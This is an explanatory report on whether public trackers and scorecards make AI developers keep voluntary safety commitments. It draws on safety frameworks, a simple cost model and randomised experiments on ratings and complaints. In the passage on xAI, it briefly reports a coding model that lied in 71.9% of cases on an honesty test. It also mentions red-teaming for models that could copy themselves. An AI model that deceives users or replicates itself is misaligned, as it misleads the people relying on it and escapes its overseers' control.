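# Can public trackers make AI developers keep their voluntary safety commitments?

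## What AI developers promised and what a public tracker does

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems have promised governments and the public that they will test their models for dangerous abilities, publish what they find, protect the models from theft and, in extreme cases, hold a model back altogether. These promises are called voluntary commitments because no law obliged the companies to make them. A company that breaks one usually faces no fine, so watchdog groups and researchers have started public trackers, which are regularly updated records of who has done what they promised. The people who build trackers generally hope that companies will keep their word if they know outsiders are watching. Whether that hope is justified depends on how companies actually behave.

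### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to eight commitments brokered by the Biden administration. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, as announced in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple signed in July 2024 and brought the number to sixteen. Under the full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies undertook to:

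1. have insiders and outside experts attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour ("red-teaming"), with attention to biological, chemical, radiological and cyber risks and to models that could copy themselves;
2. share information about risks with one another and with governments;
3. guard unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against hackers and disloyal staff;
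4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. develop watermarks or similar means of recognising AI-generated sound and images;
6. publish a report on each significant new model, covering its capabilities, its limitations and the safety tests it went through;
7. give priority to research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. build AI systems that help with problems such as climate change and cancer.

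The commitments took effect immediately, and the companies intended them to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues. Where a commitment mentioned particular models, the July text applied it only to models more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and any other model then released. A company whose models only matched the leading ones therefore had no obligations under those clauses. For the companies that signed in September, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own best model.

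These commitments set no penalties for companies that broke them. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, however, and a broken public promise could count as one, according to a law firm's note to clients, Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). There was also no system for monitoring whether the companies kept their promises or for informing the public, as Wang, Huang and colleagues noted in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) reported on the first day that some of the commitments called for third-party oversight but didn't specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

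Another gap, which Ee and O'Brien identified in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, is that the companies agreed to red-team their models but not to any rule about how the results should affect the decision to release them.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

Ten months later a second set of promises addressed that omission. On 21 May 2024, the opening day of an AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments ("frontier" meaning models that match or exceed the most advanced ones). Sixteen companies had signed. Nine had already made the White House commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the other seven: G42, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology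 Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. Four more companies joined later: 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia.

Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, held in France in February 2025. Under the text archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a company has to set thresholds at which the risk from a model would be intolerable unless mitigated, and it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed them. The company also has to explain how it will keep risks below the thresholds. If it cannot keep them there, it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". It may change its approach as the science develops, but must then publish an update with its reasons.

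The signatories also promised to be open about how they carry out the commitments, except where information would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive material "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Each company decides when the exception applies. This promise, too, carried no penalty for breaking it. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the commitments in the government's press release but added that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them. In *AI Seoul Summit*, Computer Weekly reports that it asked the responsible British ministry about mandatory rules, and a spokesperson replied that the agreements "speak for themselves".

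For anyone who wants to keep score, the Seoul text is the easier of the two, because it names a document and a date. Most of the White House commitments contain neither. (Companies signed a further accord with the White House in September 2026.)

### What a safety framework contains

A safety framework is a published document in which an AI developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and by December 2025 twelve companies had one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models, compares all twelve and shows that most follow the same basic approach. The developer picks a danger, most often help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, or the automation of AI research itself. It then defines a capability threshold, the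 level of ability at which that danger becomes severe, and tests how close its models are to it. The developer ties two kinds of safeguard to the threshold: tighter security around the model's weights and restrictions on what users can get the model to do. A framework may also include conditions for halting a model's release or development, and rules for internal oversight and for changing the document.

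OpenAI's handling of its Astra model in the summer of 2026 shows how such a framework works in practice. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company may not release a model that reaches a "High" threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. At "Critical", it needs such safeguards even during development. In cybersecurity, one way for a model to count as Critical is to find unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that early tests of Astra could not rule out that level. The company paused internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week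 pause in part of the company's training and a hold on its largest planned run, citing both the Astra finding and a separate security incident. By 1 September the company had concluded, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so.

The threshold appears to have worked as intended, but OpenAI wrote it, ran the tests and announced the result. Other frameworks leave even more to the developer's judgement. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows the company to release a model publicly even after it has crossed a threshold for misuse, if the company judges the remaining risk acceptable. One consideration is whether comparable models from other companies are already available with few safeguards. An outsider checking whether Google kept to its framework would have to judge the quality of that assessment, since there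 is no number to compare it with.

### How trackers get from a promise to a verdict

Trackers come in three forms, though some organisations combine them.

An automated tracker applies fixed rules to public data. Its operator turns each promise into a rule that specifies who must publish which document and by what date. A program checks the data on a schedule and lists any missing document as overdue until it appears. The method suits fields such as clinical trials, where researchers enter their studies in a public register with standard dates. AI developers post their frameworks on their own websites in whatever format they like, so somebody has to decide what counts as a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list of the Seoul signatories, shows the difficulty. In December 2025, it listed twelve companies that had published a framework and six that had not. It put two others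 in neither group, IBM because it had summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung because its framework covered AI that runs on devices. A program would have had to classify each as either compliant or overdue.

In a scorecard, people grade each party against a list of indicators. Wang and colleagues built theirs by splitting the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, worded as closely as possible to the original. The commitment on societal risks, for example, became four questions: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, takes steps on privacy, and takes steps to protect children. For each of the sixteen companies, they collected what the company itself had published up to the end of 2024, using an AI search tool to find documents they had missed. They then gave 480 scores, one for each company on each question,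 with a 1 where the documents were enough to show that the company had done what the question described and a 0 where they were not.

A score of zero means the graders found too little public evidence that a company had kept its promise, but the company may have kept it in private. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero for protecting model weights, which a company may have good security reasons not to discuss. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and even argue that the scheme is fairer because companies control their own scores by deciding what to disclose. A company can therefore raise its score by writing up what it was already doing.

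A change monitor records edits to published policies. The software saves a copy of each document, fetches it again at intervals, compares the two versions and stores any difference. A person then has to judge whether the difference matters. Open Terms Archive has checked 56 policies of 12 generative AI services twice a day since November 2025. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, runs a monitor called Watchtower that covers safety policies, and its staff add their own analysis of apparent violations. These monitors are useful because developers revise their policies often and do not always make the changes easy to find. Google DeepMind (2025), for example, introduced the April 2026 version of its framework in a passage added to a blog post still dated September 2025. Anthropic's changes are easier to trace because its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which had reached version 3.4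 by July 2026, comes with a changelog going back to the first version.

### Four things a tracker might improve

A claim that a tracker "works" can refer to several kinds of improvement. The simplest is punctuality, which means that the developer published the promised document by the deadline. Adequacy concerns the document's content, since a punctual document can contain very little. Disclosure compliance means publishing the promised document, complete and on time. Conduct compliance means following the document, whether or not outsiders can see it. All of these depend on the commitment staying the same, but a company can also weaken a commitment by rewriting or withdrawing it so that it requires less of the company.

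xAI's record illustrates most of these, at least as told by Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article based on the Midas Project's own tracking and so not a neutral account. The company published a draft framework in February 2025, the month of the Seoul deadline, but the draft consisted largely of placeholders, and a fuller version came six months later. A tracker that checked only for the existence of a document might have passed xAI in February. The August version contained a firm rule against deploying any model that lies more than half the time on a particular honesty test. A week later xAI released a coding model that had lied in 71.9% of cases. Its defence was that the rule did not apply to a model designed for coding.

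Frameworks also vary in adequacy among companies that have drawn less criticism. Every Seoul signatory promised to set thresholds, yet METR found capability thresholds in only nine of the twelve published frameworks. Only eight included conditions for halting development, although all the signatories had agreed to stop in the extreme case. In February 2026 Anthropic, whose framework had been one of the eight, dropped its core commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds.

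It is debatable whether that was a loss. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the governance institute GovAI, concludes that being honest about constraints is better on balance than keeping commitments a company would not follow in practice. It also raises the concern that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Pressure from a tracker to keep promises could also lead a company to weaken them, because weaker promises are easier to keep. A tracker that grades only conduct would count the resulting cleaner record as progress.

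### Cause and coincidence

A rise in compliance after a tracker's launch does not prove that the tracker caused it. The Midas Project launched its Seoul Commitment Tracker in February 2025, just as the frameworks fell due, so a company that published in the following months may simply have been finishing a late document. California and New York have also passed laws that require large developers to publish frameworks, and a company preparing for those would have improved even without a tracker. Measuring a tracker's effect requires an estimate of how the same companies would have behaved untracked. A randomised experiment provides this by choosing at random which companies are tracked. With enough companies, the two groups should be alike in everything else, so a later difference beyond what chance would produce can be attributed to tracking. Without randomisation, researchers look for a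 natural experiment, in which a law, an event or a cut-off exposed some parties to publicity and left similar ones alone. They then compare the changes in the two groups. If compliance rose from 40% to 60% among the exposed and from 40% to 55% among the rest, publicity accounts for five percentage points of the increase, provided that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. That assumption is the method's main weakness, and researchers usually test it by checking whether the groups followed similar trends beforehand. Both designs are hard to apply to AI developers because a list like METR's covers all twenty signatories of the Seoul commitments, which leaves no untracked group for comparison.

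## Why publicity might make a company keep its word

A tracker cannot fine anyone, so a bad entry causes a company only some embarrassment unless somebody reads it and responds in a way that harms the company. Such an enforcer could be a regulator, a legislature, a funder, a customer or an employee. The case for tracking AI developers therefore depends on who reads the tracker and what they can do in response.

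### A small model

Suppose that keeping a promise costs a company an amount C, such as the sales it loses by delaying a release. If the company breaks the promise, there is a chance p that somebody notices. There is then a chance q that an enforcer acts, and if one does, the company loses an amount L. On average, breaking the promise costs p × q × L, so a company that looks only at its costs keeps the promise when

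C < p × q × L.

Suppose C is 10 and L is 100. All the numbers in this example are invented. Outsiders notice one breach in ten without a tracker (p = 0.1) and nine in ten with one (p = 0.9). If enforcers act on one in twenty of the noticed breaches (q = 0.05), the tracker raises the expected loss for breaking the promise from 0.5 to 4.5. That is still less than the 10 it would cost to keep the promise, so the company breaks it. If enforcers act on half of the noticed breaches (q = 0.5), the expected loss rises from 5 to 45, and the company keeps its word.

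The tracker is equally good in both cases. With the weak enforcer, even a tracker that caught every breach would raise the expected loss only to 5. A strong enforcer is not enough alone either. If outsiders notice one breach in ten and the enforcer acts on every breach they notice, the expected loss is only 10, the same as the cost of keeping the promise.

Now suppose the company can also weaken the promise until it requires nothing, at a loss of 3 from criticism and ill feeling. The company picks whichever of its three options has the smallest loss.

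| Chance that an enforcer acts (q) | Tracker | Expected loss from breaking the promise | Choice if the company cannot weaken it | Choice if weakening costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | No | 0.5 | Break | Break |
| 0.05 | Yes | 4.5 | Break | Weaken |
| 0.5 | No | 5 | Break | Weaken |
| 0.5 | Yes | 45 | Keep | Weaken |

The company now weakens the promise in both tracked cases. With the weak enforcer, the tracker causes the weakening, because without it the company would have left the promise in place and quietly broken it. With the strong enforcer, the company would have weakened the promise even without a tracker, since 3 is less than 5.

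The tracked company facing the strong enforcer would keep its promise only if it stood to lose more than 10 by weakening it. This loss matters because AI developers have rewritten pledges. Its size depends partly on whether anyone notices the edit and objects, which is an argument for change monitors.

The model may understate how much trackers help, for at least two reasons. It treats q as fixed, although a regulator or journalist who is given dated evidence has less work to do and may be more likely to act. It also assumes that companies break promises by calculation, but a company that has forgotten a deadline may need only a reminder.

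### Reading silence as bad news

Outsiders need information to notice a breach, and AI developers control most of it. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) gives a reason why this might not matter. He imagines a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are in each box and cannot lie, but may be vague or say nothing. A buyer who hears nothing should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have earned more by saying "at least three". By the same reasoning, the buyer should take "at least six" to mean exactly six. The seller gains nothing by being vague, and might as well give the number.

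Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman who can hide facts about a product but cannot misstate them. The buyer assumes that anything hidden is unfavourable, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", so the salesman does best by revealing everything.

By this argument, the AI developer with the best safety record publishes it to stand out. The remaining developers now look worse on average, so the best of them publishes too, and this continues until only the worst has a reason to stay silent. Wang and colleagues treated silence with similar scepticism in their White House scorecard, giving a zero wherever they found too little evidence.

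The argument needs several conditions, and AI developers meet few of them fully:

- **Outsiders can check the claim cheaply.** Grossman's example is the weight of a diamond. A doctor's claim to be the best ulcer specialist in the world does not qualify, and neither does a developer's claim to have tested a model thoroughly. For qualities that are hard to check, Grossman shows that a warranty can take the place of disclosure, because the seller pays if the product fails. The voluntary AI commitments contain no such payment.
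- **The audience knows that the company has the information.** If a developer may never have run a test, its silence could mean a bad result or no result. A developer with bad news can then hide among those with none.
- **Disclosure costs nothing.** A detailed account of how a company protects its model weights could help a thief, so a careful company may also keep quiet.
- **The audience can take everything in.** Milgrom also considers a buyer who can absorb only some of the facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones. A developer that ran fifty tests could do the same with a reader who will look at five.
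- **The company knows what its audience wants.** Bond and Zeng (2018), in *Silence is Safest*, argue that a company unsure of its audience's preferences may prefer to say nothing. They cite research by Bederson and colleagues in which the restaurants with the highest hygiene ratings did not disclose them, while fairly good ones did so to stand out from worse ones. A customer who took silence as a sign of dirt would have avoided the cleanest kitchens.

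The audience also has to draw the inference, but people sometimes fail to notice a business's motive for revealing only good news, according to Big Think's popular account of the theory.

How strongly a company's silence suggests a broken promise therefore depends on what it promised. A company that promised to publish a safety framework by a certain date knows whether it has one and can easily post it, so a missing framework is good evidence of a breach. Silence about the security of model weights is much weaker evidence.

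### From publication to changed behaviour

Even full disclosure changes nothing unless people use it. Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, examined eight American policies that require companies or public bodies to publish facts about risks or performance. They describe an "action cycle", which has roughly these steps:

1. An organisation publishes information.
2. The people who could use it notice and understand it.
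3. They act differently, for example by eating at another restaurant.
4. The organisation notices the change and works out the reason.
5. It changes its own behaviour.
6. The new behaviour serves the purpose of the policy.

The cycle can break at any step. American employers must give workers data sheets on hazardous chemicals, but one study found that workers understood only about 60% of the contents. Those who did understand often found it daunting to change jobs or to persuade managers to use other chemicals. A cereal maker whose sugary brands lose sales because of the nutrition label may blame a competitor's advertising. Companies must also give sixty days' notice of large layoffs, but by then they have made the decision and it is too late to protest. Finally, an organisation may respond in a way that does no good. If shoppers switch to biscuits with less sugar but more saturated fat,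 the label hasn't made them healthier.

Los Angeles County's restaurant grades are the book's main example of a cycle that works. Since 1998 restaurants there have had to post a hygiene grade from A to C in the window, where diners see it as they choose where to eat. Managers watch their takings closely. In 2007 Fung, Graham and Weil rated the grades highly effective, along with corporate financial reporting and the disclosure of mortgage lending. They rated nutrition labels, toxic pollution reports and chemical data sheets moderately effective, and hospital safety reports and layoff notices ineffective. The successful policies had become part of the routine decisions of both the people using the information and the organisations disclosing it. In *The effectiveness of regulatory disclosure policies* (2006), Weil, Fung and colleagues call this the most important condition for success.

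An AI scorecard starts at a disadvantage by that standard. It is on a watchdog's website, it covers technical matters, and an AI company that loses a customer may never learn whether safety was the reason. Intermediaries can make up for some of this. Few mortgage applicants looked at the lending data, but community groups used it to press banks to lend more to disadvantaged customers. Journalists, investors and legislators could use an AI tracker to put similar pressure on developers.

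These findings apply only in part to voluntary commitments, because the law required the disclosures in all eight cases. The cases are evidence about what people do with facts once they have them, but AI trackers often lack the facts.

### Can staff, customers and investors do the enforcing?

The reasoning so far also applies when the enforcer isn't a government. A company with a good reputation earns profits from it every year, and can lose them. Rasmusen (1989), in *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs*, summarises a model by Klein and Leffler in which sellers keep quality high to protect future profits. If a broken promise drove away customers worth 20 a year for five years, the company would lose 100, the same as L in the example above, without any fine.

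*Full Disclosure* describes how companies that had to report toxic pollution promised cuts in response to bad publicity, demonstrations and unhappy employees. Investors can raise a company's cost of capital by selling its shares, and top managers are often paid partly in stock. Publicity can also help people inside a company who already wanted a change. When the law made chief executives sign their companies' pollution reports, some said signing forced them to focus on the total for the first time.

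AI developers may be more vulnerable to pressure from their staff than a chemical plant is, because skilled researchers can find work elsewhere. Customers are probably a weaker source of pressure. Diners avoid a dirty restaurant to protect their own health, but many AI safety commitments protect strangers who might die in an attack that a model helped someone plan, so a customer can be happy with a product even if its developer skipped safety tests it had promised.

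Some pressure that looks private also relies on the state. Banks took the community groups' complaints most seriously when they wanted to merge, because they then had to satisfy federal requirements on community lending. Much of what a bank could lose because of the groups' evidence therefore depended on the government.

A threat of future legislation could have a similar effect if good behaviour makes the legislation less likely. But companies do not always act to prevent new rules. Suijs (2019) notes that hedge funds did not become more open to head off regulation in the United States and Europe. Companies also told investors too little about executive pay, and the US securities regulator responded with ever more disclosure rules. If a company expects the same rules whether or not it keeps its promises, the threat gives it no extra reason to keep them. The problem is worse for a single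 AI developer, which bears the full burden of its own restraint while a competitor's misconduct may bring on the law anyway.

### How tracking can backfire

Withdrawing a promise is the most visible way to weaken it, but a company can also make it vaguer. If a developer replaces a named test with "appropriate testing", outsiders can hardly show that it broke its word. In the model, p could fall back from 0.9 to 0.1, and the expected loss under the strong enforcer would fall from 45 to 5. xAI's rule on honesty contained a number, so the Midas Project could accuse the company of breaking it. Other developers may decide to leave numbers out. A tracker can't record a broken promise by a company that has made none, so tracking may also discourage such companies from signing the next agreement.

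Tracking could also lead companies to disclose less. When a tracker lists only proven violations, any document a company publishes could become evidence against it, so the safest course is to publish less. A scorecard that gives zero for missing evidence encourages companies to publish more, but it penalises those with good reasons for secrecy.

Companies may also put their effort into whatever the tracker measures. *Full Disclosure* gives examples from other fields. Some factories achieved "paper reductions" in pollution by changing how they estimated it. Schools can teach to the test, and hospitals can improve their death rates by avoiding the sickest patients. Journalists ranked factories by the pounds of chemicals they released, which encouraged companies to cut pounds even though toxicity and exposure mattered more for health. An AI developer could likewise assign its safety staff to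 write documents that graders count instead of running tests that graders cannot see.

### Predictions

These arguments lead to predictions that evidence can support or contradict.

1. Tracking should change costly behaviour mainly where an enforcer is likely to act. A large improvement without any enforcer would count against the model.
2. Disclosure compliance should improve more than conduct compliance, because publishing a document usually costs far less than delaying a model.
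3. If companies miss deadlines through neglect, a private reminder should work about as well as a public listing. If they do so by calculation, publicity should work much better.
4. Performance should improve more on the items that a tracker scores than on similar items that it leaves out.
5. Where rewriting is cheap, companies under scrutiny should make their promises weaker or vaguer, and they should do so less often when someone publicises the edits.
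6. If audiences treat silence as bad news, companies with good results should publish first and most others should follow. Lasting silence from good performers would mean that the conditions for the argument do not hold.
7. If staff, customers and investors are strong enough enforcers, exposure should lead to resignations, lost sales or dearer capital, and compliance should rise even where no regulator can act.

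## Randomised experiments on public ratings and reminders

The randomised experiments on tracking come from outside AI. Their subjects were Chinese cities and factories, medical researchers, firms whose computers send spam, and American politicians. Researchers chose at random which of them to rate, report or remind. Most subjects were under a legal duty, unlike an AI developer with a voluntary commitment. Even so, the experiments give the clearest evidence on whether outside attention changes behaviour, and on whose attention is needed.

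### An outside rating of Chinese cities

China's central government requires cities to publish information about pollution, such as which factories broke the rules and what officials did about residents' complaints. Many cities do this badly. The Institute of Public and Environmental Affairs (IPE), a Chinese non-profit, scores cities from 0 to 100 on how well they comply. A city that does everything the national regulations require earns 60 points, and the other 40 are for making the information easy to find and use. IPE's ratings closely resemble a scorecard of AI developers, since IPE has no power over the cities and grades them on what they publish.

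*Non-Governmental Monitoring of Local Governments Increases Compliance with Central Mandates* (Anderson, Buntaine and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised experiment with the index in 50 cities that IPE had never rated. The researchers grouped cities with similar starting scores, then randomly selected cities within each group to have their scores published. IPE published the scores of the 25 selected cities in its annual report and on social media, and the researchers mailed the report to each city's environmental bureau. They scored the other 25 cities in the same way but did not share the scores with anyone, including the cities.

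Average scores in the published group rose from 39.9 to 48.8 after one year and 53.4 after two. In the unpublished group they rose from 39.8 to 41.5 and then 46.3, probably because China's central government was tightening its demands on all cities. Publication therefore raised scores by about seven points after one year, and the gap was about the same after two. If publication had no effect, a gap as large as the first year's would occur by chance less than once in a hundred times, and one as large as the second year's about six times in a hundred. After two years, the average city in the published group was still below the 60 points that mark full compliance with the rules.

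This estimate may be too low because unrated cities also reacted. Having a rated city in the same province improved a city's compliance almost as much as being rated itself, which shrinks the measured gap between the groups. The estimate may also be too high, because Anderson and colleagues deliberately chose cities they expected to respond well. In addition, the outcome was the index itself, so a city could raise its score by attending to whatever IPE graded. The experiment did not measure what happened to pollution or to similar information that IPE left out.

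The public played little part in the improvement. Residents of rated cities did not post more about pollution or transparency overall, and news coverage barely changed. Petitions to the environmental bureaus may have risen slightly, but the evidence is weak. Officials did care about the government above them, and all 20 whom the researchers interviewed had received instructions from higher levels to disclose more. But those higher levels rarely checked. Scoring a single city took about a week of one person's time, and a local scholar told the researchers that the authorities had carried out only one large inspection in two years. Anderson and colleagues conclude that IPE most likely helped the central government catch offenders with less effort.

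The interviews only weakly support this, because just five of the ten officials in rated cities had heard of the index. Three of the ten had used IPE's report to improve what their city published, so part of the effect may have come from telling officials what was missing.

### Public and private complaints about factories

IPE's ratings reached the public and the city governments at the same time, so the experiment cannot show whether publicity mattered. *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues, 2024) tested this directly on 24,620 industrial plants, which produce more than three quarters of China's industrial emissions. Monitors at these plants send hourly readings to the authorities, who put them online. Regulators could therefore already see the violations, and more than a third of the plants had committed at least one in 2019.

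The researchers randomly assigned each plant to a group and checked the readings every day from May to December 2020. They did nothing when a plant in the control group broke an emission standard. For violations in a second group, a volunteer complained privately by messaging the local regulator directly, using a government website or hotline, or calling the plant. For violations in a third group, a volunteer posted the complaint on Weibo, a Chinese social media site similar to Twitter, and tagged the regulator's account. The public and private complaints had essentially the same content.

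On an average day, 0.94% of the control plants were in violation. Private complaints reduced that rate by about 24%, and public complaints reduced it by about 62%. Public complaints also lowered the concentration of sulphur dioxide in the plants' emissions by 12.2% and a standard measure of organic pollution in their waste water by 3.7%. Private complaints had no clear effect on either.

Both kinds of complaint reported violations that were already in the regulators' own data, so better information cannot explain the gap. In the previous section's model, the chance that somebody notices a breach (p) was already high, and the complaints raised the chance that an enforcer acts (q). Local regulators told the researchers that politicians wanted growth and often asked them to be lenient with important employers, but that a protest over pollution could end an official's career. A complaint that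 other people can see gives officials more reason to worry about a protest.

To test this explanation, Buntaine and colleagues hired a promotion company to add "likes" and "shares" to half of the Weibo posts, again chosen at random. The promoted posts averaged 10.6 likes and shares, and the others 0.7. Regulators replied to 15.5% of the unpromoted posts, and the reply rate was about six percentage points higher for promoted ones. For promoted posts, regulators' replies were also twice as long, and regulators were over 60% more likely to show that they had inspected the plant.

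The evidence for several other explanations was weaker. The posts did not prompt other citizens to complain, and the researchers found no sign that plants had tampered with their monitors. The researchers also added a threat to take the matter to higher officials to some private messages, chosen at random, but it made no detectable difference. If fear of losing customers had driven the response, plants that make finished goods might have responded more than plants that make parts and materials, but they did not consistently do so.

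Two other details affect how widely the result applies. Compliance was cheap because almost all the large plants the researchers visited already owned the equipment they needed and sometimes switched it off to save energy. The complaints also don't seem to have drawn enforcement away from other plants. The researchers included 95% of plants in the complaint groups in some areas and 70% in others, and the plants they left out did not commit clearly more violations where complaints were more common.

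### Reports for officials and posters for residents

A third Chinese experiment appeared to give the opposite result for publicity. *Citizen monitoring of waterways decreases pollution in China by supporting government action* (Buntaine, Zhang and Hunnicutt, 2021) studied 160 small urban waterways in Jiangsu province that the authorities had classed as "black and smelly" and ordered cities to clean up. A local non-profit trained volunteers to test the water in half of them twice a month for 15 months. The researchers randomly chose who would see the results. For 20 waterways, county, city and provincial authorities received quarterly reports with scores and rankings. For another 20, volunteers put up eight to ten posters near the water for residents. Another 40 had both reports and posters, and the other 80 had no monitoring.

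Professional laboratories tested the water before and after. The reports to government reduced pollution by about 19%, but the plausible range was 1% to 37%, so the true effect could be very small. The posters had no detectable effect on water quality, littering, or how often residents contacted officials.

Hardly anyone seems to have read the posters. Each had a code that people could scan with their phones, and they did so an average of 9.3 times per waterway over the whole study. About 11% of residents near the posters said they learned about local water from community notices, compared with 12% near waterways without posters. Of the officials interviewed, 90% said they were concerned about public complaints, but the posters did not measurably increase complaints. The posters failed at the second step of the "action cycle" that *Full Disclosure* describes, because the people who could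 use the information did not notice it.

The Weibo complaints tagged the regulator, so they did not depend on anyone reading a notice, becoming angry and then contacting an official. The regulator received each complaint immediately and could see that others might be reading it too.

### Reminders and warnings

The Chinese experiments mostly worked through governments. Others went straight to the people whose behaviour the researchers wanted to change.

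American law requires the organisers of many clinical trials to post their results on a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov. In *Impact of sending email reminders of the legal requirement for posting results*, Maruani and colleagues (2014) selected 379 completed trials that had not complied and emailed the people responsible for 190 of them, chosen at random. The email was a survey that indirectly reminded them of the law and its penalties. After three months, 19% of the trials in the email group had posted results, compared with 13% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After six months, the figures were 24% and 14%. The researchers had included 48 trials by mistake, and the relative effect was larger without them.

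An increase of ten percentage points is a good result for an email, but about three quarters of the reminded trials still had no results on the register half a year later. Forgetfulness can therefore explain only part of the problem. The email also mentioned penalties, so some of those who posted results may have done so out of fear, and a reminder without any pressure may achieve less. In *Improving research transparency with individualized report cards* (2025), Franzen, Salholz-Hillel and colleagues privately sent researchers at a Berlin hospital an assessment of their own trials. Very little changed, although the study had no comparison group.

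Harrison and four colleagues pointed out in the BMJ that the register deletes contact addresses once a trial is complete, which makes it hard to repeat the exercise on a large scale. Reminding researchers early seems to help. In another study of reminder emails, described by the campaign group TranspariMED, researchers were most likely to complete an unfinished registration if they had started it less than 200 days before.

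*The Effect of Fact-checking on Elites* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2014) reports an experiment on politicians, who had no comparable legal duty to be accurate. The subjects were 1,169 state legislators in nine states where PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation, had a local partner. Before the November 2012 election, a third of the legislators received three letters warning that a bad rating could damage their reputation and chances of re-election, with examples of statements PolitiFact had rated "pants on fire". Another third received letters saying only that researchers were studying the accuracy of politicians' statements. The rest received no letters.

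By election day, PolitiFact or the press had questioned the accuracy of 5 of the warned legislators (1.3%) and 22 of the others (2.8%). This is a large relative reduction, but it is based on only 27 legislators, and six more cases in the warned group would have closed the gap. Nyhan and Reifler also used one-sided tests, which test only for an improvement and so reach significance more easily. In the simplest of these tests, chance alone would still produce a gap at least this large almost 7% of the time.

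The legislators who heard only about the study did no better than those who heard nothing, so knowing they were being watched was apparently not enough. The letters that seem to have worked described the harm a bad rating could do. However, there were so few cases that the experiment could have missed a modest effect of being watched.

Spam rankings are another case in which the main threat was to reputation. In *How Would Information Disclosure Influence Organizations' Outbound Spam Volume?*, He, Lee and colleagues (2016) argue that cybersecurity is poor partly because organisations invest too little in it. They ran a field experiment to study whether disclosing how much spam organisations send would change that. Andrew Whinston, one of the researchers, wants the American government to set up an independent body to track companies' security and name the worst offenders, according to *Spam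 Shaming to Improve Cybersecurity* from the McCombs School of Business.

In a related experiment in Asia, Zhuang, Choi and colleagues used emails and a public website to tell 631 firms how their security ranked against that of their peers (*Information Disclosure and Security Vulnerability Awareness*). These firms sent significantly less spam over time than firms that received no such information. There was also weaker evidence of a fall in fraudulent "phishing" sites among firms that did not host websites for others. The spam result is consistent with *Reputation as Public Policy for Internet Security*, in which Tang, Linden and colleagues compared countries without randomising and estimated the effect of public spam rankings at about 16%.

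Zhuang and colleagues combined emails with publicity, so their result cannot separate the effect of embarrassment from the effect of finding out about the problem. Outgoing spam often comes from computers that criminals have taken over, and the owner may not know. A firm in that position would want to fix the fault once the ranking revealed it, even without embarrassment. The result therefore doesn't prove that shame works without an enforcer.

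### Who has to be told

The table sets out who received the information in each experiment and whether outsiders could see it.

| Experiment | Who received the information | Visible to outsiders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues, city ratings | City bureaus and the public | Yes | About 7 points more on a 100-point index |
| Buntaine and colleagues, private complaints | Regulator or plant | No | 24% fewer violations |
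| Buntaine and colleagues, public complaints | Regulator, tagged in a public post | Yes | 62% fewer violations |
| Buntaine, Zhang and Hunnicutt, reports | Three levels of government | No | 19% less water pollution |
| Buntaine, Zhang and Hunnicutt, posters | Residents | Yes | No detectable effect |
| Maruani and colleagues, emails | People responsible for the trials | No | 24% posted results, against 14% |
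| Nyhan and Reifler, warning letters | Legislators | No | 1.3% had their accuracy questioned, against 2.8% |
| Zhuang and colleagues, spam rankings | Firms and the public | Yes | Less outgoing spam |

Private reports, emails and letters all appear to have had some effect, so the information did not have to be public. Publicity was also not enough by itself, because the posters failed although anyone could read them. In every experiment with a positive result, the researchers or their partners delivered the information directly to the party they wanted to influence or to somebody with power over that party. Only the posters relied on the general public to pass the message on.

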